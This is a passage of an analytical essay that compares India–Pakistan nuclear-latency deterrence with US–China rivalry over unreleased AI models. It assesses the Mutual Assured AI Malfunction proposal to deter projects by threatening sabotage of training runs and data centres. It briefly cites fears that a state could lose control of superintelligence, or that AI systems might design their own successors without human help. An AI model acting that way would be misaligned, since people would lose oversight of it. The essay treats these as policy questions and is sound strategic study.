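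However, votes at the United Nations are only indirect evidence about decisions on war. Two rivals could vote more alike because of a change of government or a shared interest in trade. *Reaping Rewards* (2024), a chapter of Fuhrmann's book, also tests for fatal military disputes, which are closer to the question in South Asia. Fuhrmann concedes a more basic problem, that his data record what a country was doing, while deterrence depends on what its rivals thought it was doing. He therefore gives more weight to his twenty case studies than to the statistics.

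In newer research, *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement*, Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom argue that earlier studies may have underestimated the importance of latency because it changes how different types of leader behave. This caution is reasonable for India and Pakistan, which both had new leaders in 1990. *Does the bomb really embolden?* re-examines an influential finding that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive. That finding relied on comparing all pairs of countries, however unlikely they were to fight. With methods that allow for differences between the pairs, the emboldening effect becomes unreliable, but nuclear-armed states are still less likely to be the targets of military disputes. Because this result concerns states with actual weapons, it supports the optimists' view of South Asia after 1998 more than their view of the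 years before.

In Fuhrmann's theory, Pakistan was among the countries less well placed to deter an attack, because it had an enrichment plant and a great deal at stake but was plainly trying to build a bomb. Such a state may still deter an enemy by threatening a delayed nuclear attack or by keeping the enemy in doubt, but with a greater risk that the enemy will strike first. Fuhrmann thinks a latent state would have to be within days of a bomb to deter an enemy that could overrun it quickly. By most estimates, Pakistan came that close only in the later 1980s, after the years when India had the strongest reason to bomb Kahuta.

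## What the South Asian record implies for rivals with uncertain AI progress

India and Pakistan each had to guess how close the other was to a usable bomb. The United States and China now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence, because companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can test them. Some writers want each government to threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects to deter it from seeking a decisive lead. The South Asian record gives reason to doubt parts of that plan, though an AI model differs from a uranium core in ways that limit the comparison.

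### What outsiders can learn about an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 the American company OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model". TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and arranged the papers in 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single AI agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt.

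OpenAI's competitor Anthropic did something similar on 2 December, when it published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question mathematicians had worked on for decades. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) notes that Anthropic credited an internal research model. The auditors rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three independent proof checkers. Outsiders could therefore verify the theorem but learn very little about the model that found it.

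Each release showed that, by that date, at least one company had a model that could do at least this much in mathematics. If each of OpenAI's 372 groups answers one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of those it tried. But a rival could not tell how long the company had had the model, how many copies it was running or what results it was withholding.

Companies also have more reason to publish mathematics than some other work. In late July 2026 Anthropic published two code-breaking results by Claude Mythos, a model that *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes as still unreleased. One was an attack on the HAWK digital signature scheme, and the other was an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. A government whose model could break a cipher its rivals relied on would probably say nothing. Published results therefore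 probably understate AI capabilities in the fields that matter most to an intelligence service.

Leaks fill some of the gaps. In *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, Palazzolo reported on a result that OpenAI had not yet announced. Foreign spies may know much more. In his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work.

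| What a rival can see | What it can infer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A released model | Its abilities, by testing it | How far the company's internal models are ahead |
| A result from an unreleased model | A minimum level of ability in one field by that date | The model's other abilities, its age and the number of copies running |
| Data centres, chip purchases and electricity use | Roughly how much computing the company could do | Whether it is training a new model or serving customers, and how efficiently |
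| Leaks and stolen files | Possibly a great deal | Whether the source is honest, complete and up to date |

In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect commercial incentives to keep AI breakthroughs fairly public. The 2026 releases partly support this view, since the companies plainly wanted the credit. But the companies chose when to publish, and a rival that first learned of a model from the announcement was already an unknown number of weeks or months behind.

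### The proposal to threaten sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence for this situation. They argue that a state that got superintelligence first, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals, threatened by either outcome, would sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from making the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

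Sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, a state could launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss this escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research and design their own successors without human help.

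*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states already have the means to disrupt a rival's AI development. The necessary data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may threaten each other with sabotage by default, even without an agreed strategy, because they will use sabotage if it is easy.

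Hendrycks and Khoja call their scheme "preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though "prevention" would be more exact.

### Objections and replies

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made them far more productive. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than its American rivals and surprised senior officials in Washington. He adds that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology.

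Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be dangerous in a race for superintelligence with or without MAIM. They propose to reduce the danger by inspecting data centres and using technology to verify where chips are. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to obtain them by making the threat. The South Asian record supports this objection. Washington had far more leverage over Pakistan than it has over China, yet never obtained the right to inspect Kahuta.

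The critics also doubt that rivals could agree on when sabotage was justified. Thousands of AIs doing research without people would be a fairly clear threshold, but companies may approach it in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. Abecassis also warns that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

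The comparison with the power grid is weak, because both governments would notice a national blackout at once. If the share of a company's research done by AI rose from 60 to 80 per cent, a foreign government might not notice for months. A precise limit would not solve the problem by itself. Reagan gave Zia an exact limit on uranium enrichment, and Pakistan exceeded it without losing any aid.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, questions whether states could carry out the threat. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be easier but less effective. MIRI points out that developers could restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per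 cent of its potential targets.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a threat of sabotage could slow both sides down, but warns that better defences may eventually leave missile attacks as the only way to carry it out. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had already predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would search the other's AI programme for signs of danger and often misread them.

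Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* criticises the parallel with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks found in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage works by disabling the project. They add that sabotage can be useful without stopping every project, since a determined state would still have to spend money on protection and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but that is a weaker claim than that sabotage would deter every state from trying.

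### Deterring an attack and deterring a project

Pakistan wanted its undeclared bomb to stop India from attacking, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to stop a state from building something. The nearest South Asian equivalents to MAIM are Morarji Desai's threat to "smash" a Pakistani bomb and the American threats to end aid. Neither stopped Pakistan's programme, though American pressure led it to pause enrichment temporarily.

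A threat against a project also has to be more certain than a threat against an attacker. A bomb that probably does not exist can still deter an attack, because the possible damage is so much greater than the gain. A saboteur, by contrast, may threaten little more than the project itself. Let *B* be the benefit of completing the project, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it and *K* the additional loss if that happens. Compared with giving up voluntarily, going ahead is worthwhile if

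(1 − *s*) × *B* > *s* × *K*.

Suppose *B* is 100 and *K*, which is mostly wasted money, is 10. The threat then deters the project only if *s* is above 100 ÷ 110, or about 91 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND: a state that halts its programme loses the programme, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. A state that expects its rival to continue has even less reason to halt.

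The saboteur could also threaten wider damage. If *K* is 500, a chance of about 17 per cent is enough to deter. But the saboteur would then be threatening something close to a war, in which it would suffer too, so the target has less reason to believe the threat. MIRI likewise concludes, without a calculation, that sabotage is probably too weak to deter if it only delays AI development, and that anything stronger carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

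Advanced AI might also deter attacks on its owner, as Pakistan hoped its bomb would. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it would change much between nuclear powers. He thinks AI is unlikely to enable a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence, partly because nobody could test either under real conditions. If he is right, the nuclear weapons that the United States and China already have will protect them from conquest, whoever wins the AI race. Pakistan had no such protection in the early 1980s. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

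### Parallels with the crises

Writers on MAIM take their comparisons mainly from the Cold War and Iran. The parallels with India and Pakistan are inferences from the South Asian record, but they rely on general points about AI that several of these writers make.

Karl Mueller, whose paper is also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability will depend less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. India and Pakistan acted on mistaken beliefs more than once. In 1984, Indira Gandhi's advisers apparently believed Pakistan had weapons material before it did. Pakistan later began work on delivering a bomb by air after reports, probably false, that Indian fighters could carry one. A false report of a Chinese or American AI breakthrough could similarly cause a rival to start a real project.

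Such reports would be hard to evaluate because the people who know most have reasons to mislead. Mueller notes that companies gain investment by advertising how powerful their AI will become. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, expects governments to understate their progress to avoid sabotage. A foreign intelligence service could therefore receive both boasts and denials about the same laboratory, much as India heard from A. Q. Khan that Pakistan had a bomb and from the Pakistani government that it had none.

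India had an incentive to strike early, because a raid on Kahuta would have been most useful before the plant had produced weapons material. AI rivals may also believe that time is running out. The pressure could be stronger for them, since a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to block any later attack. But an early attack could achieve less against an AI project. India could have set Pakistan back several years by destroying its centrifuges, whereas an AI company that lost a data centre might still have copies of its model elsewhere.

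India did not strike even when it had good reason to, most likely because Pakistan could have bombed Indian reactors in return. The United States and China would each have to consider the same risk to their own data centres before attacking the other's. The alternatives to attacking matter too. India could build its own bomb, and Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans lead in AI while it stole what it could and put the technology to better use.

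In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely overall. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match or exceed human abilities, than to prevent a rival's monopoly. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, when Pakistan had none, so it was in a similar position when it considered attacking Kahuta.

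MAIM faces a further difficulty because a saboteur that hides its role will find it hard to send a clear warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter without attribution, and also that a country can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The second claim is doubtful if the sabotage is covert, because engineers who find corrupted data in a training run may blame a software fault or suspect the wrong country. India had a similar problem in 1987, when it ignored Khan's threat partly because it could not tell whom he was speaking for.

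The United States and China also have no equivalent of the powerful outsider that could inspect the Indian and Pakistani armies in 1990 and reassure each side about the other. No country has comparable influence over both. Independent testers and auditors might provide a little of that reassurance, but checking a published proof is much easier than establishing that a company has no stronger model.

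Governments would also have to decide what counts as possessing a dangerous AI. American lawyers concluded that Pakistan would possess a bomb if it had all the parts, even in different places. By that standard, a company with a suitable model and enough chips might possess the means for an intelligence recursion before it had started one. Its assembly time would be however long it took to copy the model onto those chips and set it to work. This broad definition might cover every leading AI company, but a narrower one that counted only research programmes already running would leave rivals very little warning.

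### How an AI model differs from a uranium core

Kreps and colleagues contrast nuclear weapons, which inspectors can count, with code, which developers can copy, hide or disclose selectively.

| Uranium core | AI model | Consequence for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| A physical object that inspectors can weigh | A set of files that its owner can copy | Destroying one copy does not remove the capability |
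| A bomb either has one or does not | Ability increases by degrees, and unevenly between fields | There may be no obvious moment to act |
| Held by a government | Held mostly by companies | A government may not control, or fully know, what its own laboratories have |
| Little use except in a weapon | Useful for ordinary work | Giving it up is expensive, and having it need not threaten anyone |

Government leaders may not know what their own country's AI companies are developing, a problem that was less serious in South Asia. Benazir Bhutto had to learn about Pakistan's bomb from American officials, but the army that kept it secret was at least part of the state. If a Chinese leader asked an American president to stop a private research project, the president might first have to ask the company whether it existed. Sarah Kreps warns that competition between companies, whose aims can differ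 from their governments', might itself cause a crisis.

AI's civilian usefulness may be its most important difference from nuclear weapons, because it affects whether restraint is possible. Pakistan could have given up its nuclear cores without making its factories or hospitals less productive, but a state that stopped developing AI would lose economic benefits as well as military ones. It could also have peaceful reasons for building a model that its rivals feared, so a large AI project is much weaker evidence of its owner's intentions than the secret plant at Kahuta was.

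### Could chips play the part of uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues liken AI chips to uranium. Advanced chips are physical objects with a fragile supply chain, and a large project needs many of them in buildings that are hard to hide. MIRI would therefore set limits earlier than Hendrycks and colleagues do, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals would then not have to judge whether a particular model was close to superintelligence, although MIRI concedes that the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Similarly, the five per cent enrichment limit that Reagan wanted from Zia would have meant that Washington did not have to judge how close Pakistan was to a bomb.

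Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they help make the product without becoming part of it. The number of machines limits how quickly their owner can work, but the same machines can serve harmless purposes. Inspectors at a centrifuge plant can take a sample and measure how far the owner has enriched the uranium. But inspectors at a data centre could not learn what its chips had computed unless the owner showed them its software and records, which it would probably regard as secret.

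A count of chips also becomes less informative as methods improve. The International Atomic Energy Agency can give a rough figure for the uranium needed for a first bomb, but nobody knows how many chips superintelligence would need, and DeepSeek-R1 showed how quickly such an estimate could go out of date. Small accounting errors could matter too. In a country with, say, a million advanced chips, a 5 per cent error would leave the use of 50,000 unexplained.

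Limits on chips would therefore be most useful for slowing future projects. They would reveal little about models companies had already trained, just as Pakistan's pause in enrichment in 1989 left its existing cores intact. Enforcement could be difficult even with good evidence. Washington needed Pakistan's help too much to punish it for exceeding the five per cent limit, and governments might be equally reluctant to act against AI companies that their economies and armed forces depended on.

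### Inspection, resilience and restraint

Vaynman and Volpe think that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's armed forces. Inspectors checking limits on AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead. Its members would make military AI systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols. This might help rivals count AI-equipped weapons, but it would do little to reveal a research model that a company used only internally.

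Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty is more dangerous than fast progress that rivals can observe. She thinks governments could track computing capacity and energy use without intrusive inspections. South Asia offers some support for her concern, since India had its strongest reason to attack while Pakistan's bomb was unfinished. But her argument assumes that a faster race would remain reasonably open. In the same collection, Brundage warns that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. A government that feared losing might demand more secrecy as well as more speed.

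Other researchers at RAND put more weight on surviving mistakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's new weapons, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show that shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could give rivals a reason to cooperate. Resilience would help a state that cannot tell how advanced its rival is, because defences against sabotage are useful whatever the rival's progress. But it would also weaken MAIM's threats, which Hendrycks and Khoja would regard as a step towards an uncontrolled race.

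Mazarr combines resilience with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. He does not claim that promises would be enough, since the two countries trust each other too little. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites is an encouraging precedent, although Mazarr does not cite it. An AI version could include a similar yearly exchange of lists, naming data centres but revealing nothing about the models inside. Neither government would learn how far the other had advanced, but the agreement might make that uncertainty less dangerous.
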